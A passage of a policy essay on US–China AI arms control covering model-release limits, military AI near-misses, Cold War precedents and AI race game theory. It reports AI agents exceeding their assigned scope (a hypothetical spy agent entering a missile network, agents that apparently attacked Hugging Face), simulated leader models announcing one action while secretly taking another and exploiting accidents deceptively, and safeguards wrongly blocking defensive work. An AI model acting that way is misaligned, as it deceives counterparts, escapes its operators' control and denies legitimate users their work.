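It is especially hard in biology to tell a terrorist's laboratory from a state's, or weapons research from vaccine research. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a grant application that Anthropic's systems declined to help write. The project would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, better at spreading and evading immunity. Such work can lead to vaccines, and the researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

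*Trump-Xi Summit*, written by Nathan Paxton for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, applies Jervis's work on misperception to this problem. Paxton suggests that if the United States seeks superiority in AI and shuts China out, Beijing may also become more suspicious of American intentions on bioweapons. If both countries expanded their defensive research on dangerous pathogens after a terrorist attack, each could see the other's research as a threat. This security dilemma could start an arms race even if neither country was involved in the attack.

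### Limits on access, release and development

A government can limit who has access to the AI models a company hosts, which models a company may release for anyone to download, or which models a company may develop at all. A terrorist attack is a strong argument for limiting access and release, but a weaker one for limiting development.

In the earlier worked example, racing risked disaster, so fear could make restraint worthwhile. In an AI-enabled attack, the disaster comes from letting the wrong people use a model. A government that fully accepts this danger can restrict access to its best models and still keep building better ones.

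One argument for going further is that, if dangerous abilities spread quickly, slowing the most advanced models would also delay terrorists' access to similar abilities. Hedlin cites a British estimate from July 2026 that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. The objection that limits also hold back defenders applies here too, and the attack on Hugging Face gives it some support. CBS News notes that the company used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed American models misclassified its work as hacking.

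A limit on releasing models has an unusual advantage as an arms control measure, because a company that breaks it does so in public. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the chance of detecting a breach would be high even without access to the other country's data centres. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), by Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, argues that cooperation on open models would require less trust than cooperation on closed ones, because researchers anywhere can check whether a published model meets an agreed safety standard.

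But detection would come too late to undo the damage. Someone could also leak the weights anonymously, leaving the government to deny involvement. American export controls would not solve this. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they work only at certain chokepoints, since developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Companies in a third country might also publish a similar model.

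The larger obstacle is the unequal burden. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed already, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would require little of them. China would give up part of its main strategy for spreading its technology. It would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips, and MacCarthy and Schonander think Washington should not even consider that trade. The Wire China article warns that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. A narrower rule would reduce the problem. For instance, both countries could ban the release of any model found, under an agreed test, to help with bioweapons after testers have tried to strip out its safeguards, and leave all other open models alone.

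Some Americans would oppose even that. Hedlin wants the United States to build safer open-weight models so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones. Congressman Ro Khanna told Rogin and Frankel's publication that America has to lead on open-source AI. Their approach could reduce the number of people who use badly protected models, but a terrorist would still choose the least protected model available.

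### The five tests

An attack on this scale would easily meet the test of severity, and nobody could hide the deaths, but the role of AI would be less visible. If the attackers used the closed American model, only Washington would have the full record at first. If they used the Chinese open-weight model, both governments could examine the software but might never learn exactly how the attackers used it.

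If a sect claimed responsibility and neither country had reason to protect the sect, both governments would probably explain the attack the same way. They would be less likely to agree on how much to blame the model. Ghouta suggests they could still reach a practical agreement, as long as it did not require either side to accept the other's account.

The hardest condition for cooperation is that each government must believe its own country's AI systems could cause the next attack. Beijing could blame an attack that used an American model on corporate greed, and Washington could blame one that used a Chinese model on reckless openness. Each government could check whether its own country's models pose the same risk by asking them the attackers' questions. If American and Chinese models both gave dangerous help once testers had removed the safeguards, it would be harder for either government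 to blame the other country.

A verifiable measure is only partly ready. China's tiers for open models are a domestic policy, and the two countries have no common test for deciding which models are too dangerous to publish. Unless they agree on one, the most plausible results of an attack are incident notification, perhaps shared testing, and access controls that each country adopts for itself. A common test would make it possible to agree on a narrow limit on release. Agreement would be more likely after an attack with an American model than after one with a Chinese model that Washington had spent weeks denouncing. A limit on development would require some further reason to think that the models are dangerous even in the hands of the governments and companies that own them.

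## Would a near-miss in military AI lead to limits?

An AI-enabled attack gives governments a reason to fear malicious users, while a near-miss in military AI would give them a reason to fear that the systems their own armed forces rely on could fail. But few people, if any, would die in a near-miss, so its influence would depend on how seriously governments took what nearly happened. One such event between the United States and China is already public.

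### The Chinese ship in the Middle East

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, as Lillis and Cohen revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells CNN's account in the most detail. An analyst in US special operations gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report. Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when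 officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

The evidence is thinner than for the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, CNN could not find out what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. No other US–China military near-miss involving AI appears to be public.

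One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which may be an overstatement. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and followed it for weeks until inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none on board. The US government refused to apologise and the Chinese government was furious, but the two countries did not come close to fighting. Boarding a ship by force during a war would have been more dangerous. Still, the Yinhe case shows that American intelligence could make this kind of mistake without AI.

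People took part at every stage of the 2026 incident. The analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest, and the officers who received the report could have asked where it came from. Only the last check worked. According to TRT Haber's *ABD ordusu yapay zeka hatası yüzünden Çin gemisine baskın düzenlemekten son anda*, the Pentagon has no standard rule requiring a person to verify AI-generated intelligence before it circulates. A raid on the ship would have satisfied the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement, because people would have ordered it and carried it out.

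A human warning can also get lost. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an American strike in the same war that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the tool that stored the note was not connected to the official target database. A better model would not have fixed this data failure unless someone had also linked the two systems.

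Supporters of faster military AI can see the ship incident as a success, since officials found the error before anyone boarded. The American nuclear industry defended itself in a similar way after Three Mile Island. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 aims to give advanced AI tools to three million military and civilian staff, and its supporters think the greater danger is falling behind China. But one of CNN's sources said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, which would mean the military is relying on the last check more often than it should.

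### A collision near Taiwan and a stray cyber agent

Suppose an uncrewed Chinese patrol boat is following an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. The destroyer turns, the boat's navigation software misjudges the turn, and the boat tears a hole in the destroyer's hull. A second boat is approaching, and the destroyer's captain has perhaps a minute to decide whether to sink it. An operator on the Chinese coast could order the second boat to stop, if the radio link works and he realises what has happened.

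The captain doesn't know whether anyone ordered the Chinese boat to hit his ship. The boat's operator knows that he didn't order it, but he can't yet tell whether the software failed or the Americans jammed it. If the captain holds his fire, the two countries will probably explain the same near-miss differently.

A cyber near-miss could leave the two governments knowing even less about what happened. Suppose an American intelligence agency sends an AI agent to copy shipping records from a Chinese port. The agent finds a password that also opens a missile unit's supply network, and enters that network to look for better records. Chinese defenders discover the intruder and cannot tell whether it is stealing files or preparing to disable launchers before a war. The American operators may not know that the agent has strayed, as OpenAI took days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.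 To prevent the intrusion, they would have had to block the agent from unapproved networks in advance or watch it as it worked. Once they found out, telling Beijing the truth would mean admitting to espionage.

In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a channel for situations like these. Each side would quickly send a few facts: when the anomaly happened, what it affected, how confident the sender is about the cause, any signs that someone faked it, and what the sender is doing to contain it. Neither side would use the channel to settle blame. In the cyber example, Washington could say that an automated tool had left its assigned network and that it was withdrawing the tool, without saying what the tool was for. The message would still reveal that the tool existed, so officials might prefer to say nothing and hope that China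 had not noticed.

### What followed the Cold War scares

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the leaders of both countries thought war was possible. American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter in which Khrushchev proposed a way to end the crisis. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

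The hotline fixed a problem that the crisis had exposed. The treaty dealt with an older issue, since nuclear tests had not caused the crisis and the three governments had been discussing a ban since 1958. The scare made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to finish those talks. Because they could not agree on inspections, they left out underground tests and banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both countries went on testing underground and building weapons. China, which was preparing its first nuclear test, denounced the treaty.

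The Incidents at Sea Agreement came from many smaller scares. American and Soviet warships harassed each other throughout the 1960s, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Washington proposed talks in 1968, Moscow accepted in 1970, and the two governments signed the agreement on 25 May 1972. Each navy promised to keep clear of the other's ships, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them, to use agreed signals, and to give notice of dangerous exercises. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints, and mostly continued to when relations were bad.

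There were two nuclear scares in 1983. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. In November NATO held an exercise called Able Archer to practise the procedures for using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on alert.

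Historians disagree about how much Able Archer frightened Moscow. American intelligence analysts judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack. Reviewers working for the White House took the danger much more seriously in a 1990 report, which was declassified in 2015. The historian Simon Miles has since used Eastern bloc archives to argue that there was no real war scare.

The effect on President Ronald Reagan is also in dispute. A week after the exercise he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech. But a television film about nuclear war and a briefing on American war plans had also shaken him that autumn, and the most alarming intelligence about Able Archer seems to have reached him later. He did not sign the treaty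 on intermediate-range missiles until December 1987, with a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. At most, the scare helped prepare Reagan to respond to Gorbachev.

### Hainan and the balloon

The American record with China is less encouraging. On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The American ambassador struggled for hours to get Chinese officials to answer his calls. The United States secured the crew's release with a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death, and the Pentagon then cut back military contacts with China. The two defence ministries did not agree on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft until 2014 and 2015, and those rules are voluntary.

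In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington said it was for spying, while Beijing said it was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. The US secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing, and after an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February, China refused a call from the US defence secretary. Beijing had suspended several military channels the previous August, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restore them.

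### Why some scares led to agreements

In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared nuclear war. In 2001 and 2023, the American and Chinese governments each mainly thought that the other had violated its rights. China objected to American spy planes flying near its coast at all, so it had little interest in making the flights safer. Chinese officials have compared safety rules for these flights to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. The United States and the Soviet Union had more reason to make their 1972 agreement, because their ships followed each other around the world and both navies wanted protection.

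The same objection could block a rule on uncrewed vehicles. If most encounters involve American drones near the Chinese coast, Beijing may see a safety rule as permission for them to be there. Beijing would have more reason to accept such a rule if Chinese drones also operated near Hawaii or Guam.

Kennedy and Khrushchev also managed the Cuban crisis themselves through private letters, and Kennedy found it easier to compromise because he kept secret his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. The 2023 Chinese balloon, however, was visible from the ground, and American politicians were demanding that Biden shoot it down, while Xi may not have known where it was. A public scare can put AI on the political agenda, but it can also make concessions harder because they look like surrender.

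The United States and the Soviet Union also had talks and draft agreements to return to. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such a crisis arrives. The US–China record only partly supports this. The two militaries had held regular talks on maritime safety since 1998, but the ambassador's calls still went unanswered in 2001. A channel helps if the officials at the other end have permission to use it, which in Beijing may depend on the top leadership.

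These differences explain the cases fairly well, but there are only a handful of cases, and Weisiger may be right to doubt that technical scares did much to get governments to negotiate. The hotline was the only Cold War agreement that came directly from problems in a single crisis.

### What happens when AI models play the leaders

Kitsch Liao's complaint that there are too few concrete scenarios is becoming less true. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other in simulated nuclear crises. The models played 21 games over 329 turns, each acting as the leader of a nuclear-armed power. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear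 war.

In every game, at least one model threatened to use nuclear weapons. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or something worse in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the model that had made the choice was told of the mistake. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened when an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. Some models also tried to take advantage of their own accidents. After one, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to use that impression to keep the territory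 it had gained.

A real government might be tempted to do the same. If an uncrewed Chinese boat rams an American destroyer and US ships then keep their distance, an admiral in Beijing may be in no hurry to explain that a software fault caused the collision.

The results are weaker evidence about real crises than the percentages suggest. Each model played only 14 times, counting a game against itself as two. Every game had a declared winner, which may have encouraged escalation, and the models were assigned types of leader to play, including one with a high tolerance for risk. GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive when a scenario had a deadline, but Payne notes that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The models also acted as heads of state, while armed forces mostly use AI to analyse information and offer advice.

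Other experiments come closer to that role. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which compared AI models with national security experts in a US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute, reports more favourable results from an exercise on a Taiwan Strait conflict. An AI version of the US National Security Council proposed plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid that the human team had not considered, though the humans focused better on the most urgent decisions.

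Payne published his code, so Chinese researchers could run the same simulated crises with Chinese models and give Beijing evidence about its own systems. But the evidence would come from a game, and generals on both sides could reasonably say they would never let a chatbot command a war.

### The near-miss that nobody reports

A real near-miss would be harder to dismiss, but the military involved would have strong reasons to hide it. Disclosure can reveal intelligence sources and embarrass commanders. It can also show an enemy how to fool the system. For example, an enemy who learns that a certain kind of manifest confused a chatbot can produce more of them. After the ship story appeared, a Pentagon official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports "as a matter of policy" (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

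Beijing may therefore have learned of the planned raid on a Chinese ship only months later, from an American news channel. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. The article appeared in Global Times, which suggests that the Chinese authorities were content to present the incident as a reason for cooperation. They could do so without embarrassing themselves, since the mistake was American.

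Chinese forces could make the same mistake. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* uses Chinese military publications, patent applications and procurement records to study how the People's Liberation Army is applying generative AI to intelligence work. If a Chinese analyst has already caused a similar false alarm, US officials are unlikely to learn of it from a leak to the Chinese press.

Secrecy limited the influence of some of the most frightening Cold War events. The public did not learn about Petrov's false alarm until the 1990s. Few Americans knew before 2002 that officers on a Soviet submarine had argued over firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban crisis. Neither event could have persuaded American negotiators at the time.

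A near-miss that leaks does not necessarily lead to limits either. In November 1979, exercise data got into the American warning system, which falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. The press found out, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter about the danger. Washington rejected his complaint, and relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the next month.

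The United States and the Soviet Union had already partly addressed this problem in 1971, when they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each had to notify the other immediately of certain events, such as an unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon or a warning system detecting unidentified objects, but only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China could similarly agree to report an AI failure when the other side was likely to notice its effects and misread them. This would cover the patrol boat and probably the cyber agent. It would not have covered the ship report, which officials caught before the boarding began, unless Chinese forces had seen the aircraft coming.

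### Which limits could each side check?

The ship incident fails the test of being visible to both sides, because Beijing has no access to the records. A collision between uncrewed vehicles would pass more easily, since both countries would have radar tracks and video. They might still argue over whether a software fault, jamming or an order caused the collision.

The severity of a near-miss depends on how close the two countries came to fighting, which is hard to establish even decades later, as the argument over Able Archer shows. The country whose system failed would have good evidence that its own AI could cause a disaster, but its rival could blame the failure on the other country's carelessness. A near-miss that involved both countries' software might be the most persuasive. If an American drone and a Chinese drone each reacted to the other's manoeuvres until they collided, neither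 government could easily say that its own system was safe.

A near-miss would also point to different limits depending on its cause. Some of these are much easier to check than others.

| Possible limit | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|
| Uncrewed ships and aircraft keep an agreed distance from crewed ones | Yes, with radar and cameras |
| Uncrewed vehicles carry visible markings and signal when they lose contact with their operators | Mostly, though a fault could look like cheating |
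| Each side reports AI failures that the other might mistake for an attack | Only if it notices the failure itself |
| No AI agents in networks that serve nuclear forces | Rarely, and it may not know whose agent it has found |
| A person verifies AI-generated intelligence before troops act on it | No, because this happens inside a headquarters |

Rules on distance and signals are the closest to the 1972 agreement. They govern behaviour that the other side can observe, so they avoid the inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Neither country would have to reveal its software or build fewer drones. The seat belt objection is probably a bigger obstacle than verification.

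A limit on AI agents in nuclear networks would matter more in a crisis, but both countries want to spy on each other's most dangerous forces. Each would therefore suspect the other of cheating, and would take an agent that accidentally entered one of these networks as proof.

Outsiders cannot check whether a military follows the rule that would have prevented the ship report, but each military has its own reasons to adopt it, since it gains nothing from raiding the wrong ship. Washington and Beijing could announce such a rule in parallel, as they did with human control over nuclear launches. The difficulty would be inside each military, because commanders also want intelligence quickly and an extra check takes time.

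## Does parity make restraint more likely?

Parity would make racing look less rewarding, whereas an attack, a near-miss or evidence of misalignment would make AI look more dangerous. A government that raced despite parity would take on the expense and the danger without gaining the advantage it wanted. But some researchers worry most about races between nearly level rivals, because each then gains the most from skimping on safety.

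These arguments describe different situations. In a close race, the two countries are nearly level, but one of them can still win. Under parity, neither can win, even if one is somewhat ahead.

### If neither side can win

In the earlier worked example, leaving disasters aside, each side got 3 if both showed restraint, 1 if both raced, 5 if it raced alone and 0 if it held back alone. A side is tempted to race when its rival holds back because it would get 5 instead of 3. If parity cuts the 5 to 2, a side that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, even if AI carries no risk of disaster.

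Each side still needs some trust, because holding back alone is worse than racing together. Let T be the payoff from racing alone before any disaster, and let p again be the probability of a disaster that costs each side 10. Restraint is at least as good as racing when the chance q that the other side restrains itself satisfies:

q ≥ 1/(4 − T + 10p)

With no risk of disaster and T at 2, a government needs to be at least 50% sure that its rival will hold back. If T is 2.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. Parity also means that a smaller scare is enough to remove the temptation to race alone. When T is 5, p must be above 0.2, but when T is 3.5, it only needs to be above 0.05.

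T could still be high even if the two countries are level today, because Beijing would move ahead if Washington stopped and Beijing did not. T would be low only if that lead was unlikely to last or gave Beijing little power over the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without a decisive advantage, a race has no definite end, and the countries that fell behind might catch up in time.

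*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions two reasons a lead might not be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Other analysts think spies would soon copy any breakthrough. Rendall and his co-authors reply that a government that wrongly fears a disarming strike may still be quick to attack in a crisis.

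### If one side still can

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

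A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not care who wins when e is 0, and it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, since its AI works only that often. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety at which its rival has no reason to overtake it:

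s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e

When e is 1, a team that leads by 0.5 keeps half of the possible safety. A team that leads by 0.1 keeps a tenth, so its AI causes a disaster nine times out of ten. Two equal teams take no precautions.

Parity affects both parts of this formula. A narrower gap lowers Δ and makes the race more dangerous, but if losing matters less, e falls and the race becomes safer. If the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 while e stays at 1, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If e also drops to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8.

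Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and importance of capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
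| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A higher μ means that capability matters more and skipping precautions matters less. A team that knows it is weak drops precautions to compensate, and a leader drops them if it knows its rival is close behind. When enmity is lower, it can be safer for each team to know both teams' capabilities than only its own, as the last row shows.

The result is about knowledge of capabilities, not dangers. If American officials showed Beijing exactly how good their best AI model was, they might make the race worse. Telling Beijing how the AI had misbehaved would not have the same effect in the theoretical model, but in practice disclosing either capabilities or dangers often reveals the other, as the Hugging Face transcripts would.

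The teams in the model play once and cannot negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out, but warn that secrecy could make them harder to reach. Their results show how badly a close race can go without an agreement, which gives close rivals a reason to want one.

### Would the threat of attack stop a race?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main premise of the case for racing, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. It argues that if this is true, racing is extremely dangerous, because rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. An AI stronger than any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

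They conclude that states are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state would then do better to hold back if it saw more than about an 11% chance that its rival would do the same. The threshold is this low because racing alone is worth only 2. A government confident of controlling superintelligence might value racing alone at 9, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

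The weak point is the assumption that states seek only security. Katzke and Futerman adopt it to criticise racers on their own terms, since racers usually say they want to prevent a Chinese victory. A government that also wanted to dominate, or expected large economic gains from winning, would have different payoffs.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a tradeoff for the leader. China might refrain from attacking an American project if it thought it could win the race, but the two countries would then be so close that neither could spare resources for safety. A comfortable American lead would leave more time for safety work but give China more reason to attack.

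AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) summarises their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, from *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under this proposal, a country that saw its rival getting close to superintelligence would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even missiles. Because both countries would expect this, neither would try to gain a monopoly.

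The threat of sabotage would, in effect, create parity between countries with unequal AI. If sabotage succeeds with probability v, and success reduces the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 1, then the average payoff from racing alone is 5 − 4v. That is less than 3 when v is above one half. This calculation leaves out retaliation by the victim.

Sabotage can deter a race only if each country can tell what the other is building. In an example from the AI Frontiers article, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and the United States mistakes the stockpiling for a rush to build superintelligence. American officials might then attack a harmless project. They might also miss a real superintelligence project that relied on a new algorithm. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no clear red lines comparable to those for nuclear weapons, and that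 a victim may struggle to identify its attacker.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Supporters reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage would be self-defence. Beijing and Washington would probably each see their own actions as self-defence.

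### Did Soviet parity bring about SALT I?

On 26 May 1972 US President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreements known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

The order of events supports the view that parity mattered. In January 1964, when the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the freeze, which would have kept it behind. In June 1967 Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and Kosygin refused. By then the Soviet Union was building launchers quickly. It agreed to talks in 1968, but its invasion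 of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969. By 1972 it had about 1,600 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, including some under construction, compared with 1,054 American ones.

Cost was another reason to negotiate. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the price of a heavy missile defence system at $40 billion and argued that the Soviet Union could defeat it by adding more missiles. In 1969 the Senate split evenly over a much smaller system. Nixon might never have got the money for a large one, so he gave up less than it seemed by agreeing to limits. He also faced an election in November 1972. Soviet troops had clashed with China's on the border in 1969, and Brezhnev may have wanted better relations with Washington after Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972.

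Satellites let the two countries check compliance with the agreement without admitting inspectors. American satellites had photographed Soviet missile sites since the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union had its own satellites. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. But satellites already existed when Moscow rejected the 1964 freeze, so they cannot be the only reason it later changed its mind.

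The most plausible reading is that parity removed the Soviet objection to a freeze, and that what the two sides could freeze depended largely on what they could verify by satellite. Each side could count the other's launchers from space but had much more difficulty telling how many warheads a missile carried. The United States had begun putting several warheads on a single missile in 1970. The interim agreement did not limit this, and both countries' warhead totals rose for years.

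The 1972 launcher limits also show that parity doesn't require equal numbers. The United States accepted fewer launchers partly because it had more warheads and bombers, and neither country could destroy enough of the other's forces to escape retaliation. Some American politicians still objected, and Congress asked for equal limits in any later treaty. Giving up an AI lead might be just as hard politically, even if the lead gave Washington little power over Beijing.

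### How wide is the gap now?

Satellite images can show a data centre but not how good the model inside it is. Open models trailed the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months overall as of May 2026, and by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability as of July, according to the estimates cited earlier.

The true gap between China and the United States could be wider or narrower than either estimate, because Chinese companies may have better models that they have not published, and American companies use models internally before they release them.

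How much a gap in months matters also depends on how fast AI improves. A rival six months behind has about 70% of the leader's ability if that ability, on some scale, doubles every year, but only an eighth if it doubles every two months. Katzke and Futerman think gradual progress would let other countries keep up, while a sudden leap could give the first country to make it a decisive advantage. If AI began to speed up AI research greatly, a six-month gap that had looked like parity could become decisive.

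Computing power is a separate measure. Chinese laboratories are short of it, but counting only the chips in China would understate how much they can use, because they can rent chips abroad.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap in its controls. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Data centres that already provide this much access have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them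 on.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of similar processing power to train the model behind its R1 system, so the limit is low enough to affect serious training. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when a data centre's chips are used to train models for Chinese companies.

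### Export controls as a bet on a lasting lead

Export controls are partly a bet that the United States can keep its lead long enough to benefit from it, possibly by gaining more time for safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that if strong chip controls and very strong security kept the US ahead, it might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term. Washington could limit its own companies without worrying that another country would build the most advanced systems first. This corresponds to the case in the Armstrong model where the leader is far enough ahead for complete safety.

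The United States does not yet have all of this. The AI Frontiers article describes security at Western laboratories as lax. The November rule also formally removed a Biden-era control on exports of advanced model weights, though the government had never enforced it. The Trump administration has shown little interest in using the American lead to slow down.

The controls may also face legal challenges. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department previously advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, and it supported a bill to change the law. Its announcement attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale sees as evidence of a split within the government. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, as Global Times (2026) reported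 on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

If the bet succeeds, the United States could slow down alone and would have little need to bargain. If it fails, Washington will have delayed parity and deepened Beijing's suspicion of safety talks. Now may be an especially hard time to reach an agreement. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who wants both tighter controls and safety agreements, said at a panel reported by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates talks on AI cooperation. Washington has a lead to protect, and Beijing can hope for better terms later, as Moscow could in 1967.

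### Why parity is hard to recognise

Governments act on what they believe about the gap, and they can be badly wrong. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to watch, but the AI Frontiers article argues that new algorithms, better model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

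Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Two governments could study the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead. They might even go to war, each expecting to win. In the payoff example, suppose racing alone is really worth 2. If Washington thinks its lead will last and Beijing thinks it is about to overtake, each may put the value at 5. Both would then race, though neither could get a payoff of 5.

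Each side also has reasons to mislead the other. A country that feared sabotage would want to hide its progress, while one that wanted to negotiate as an equal might exaggerate it.

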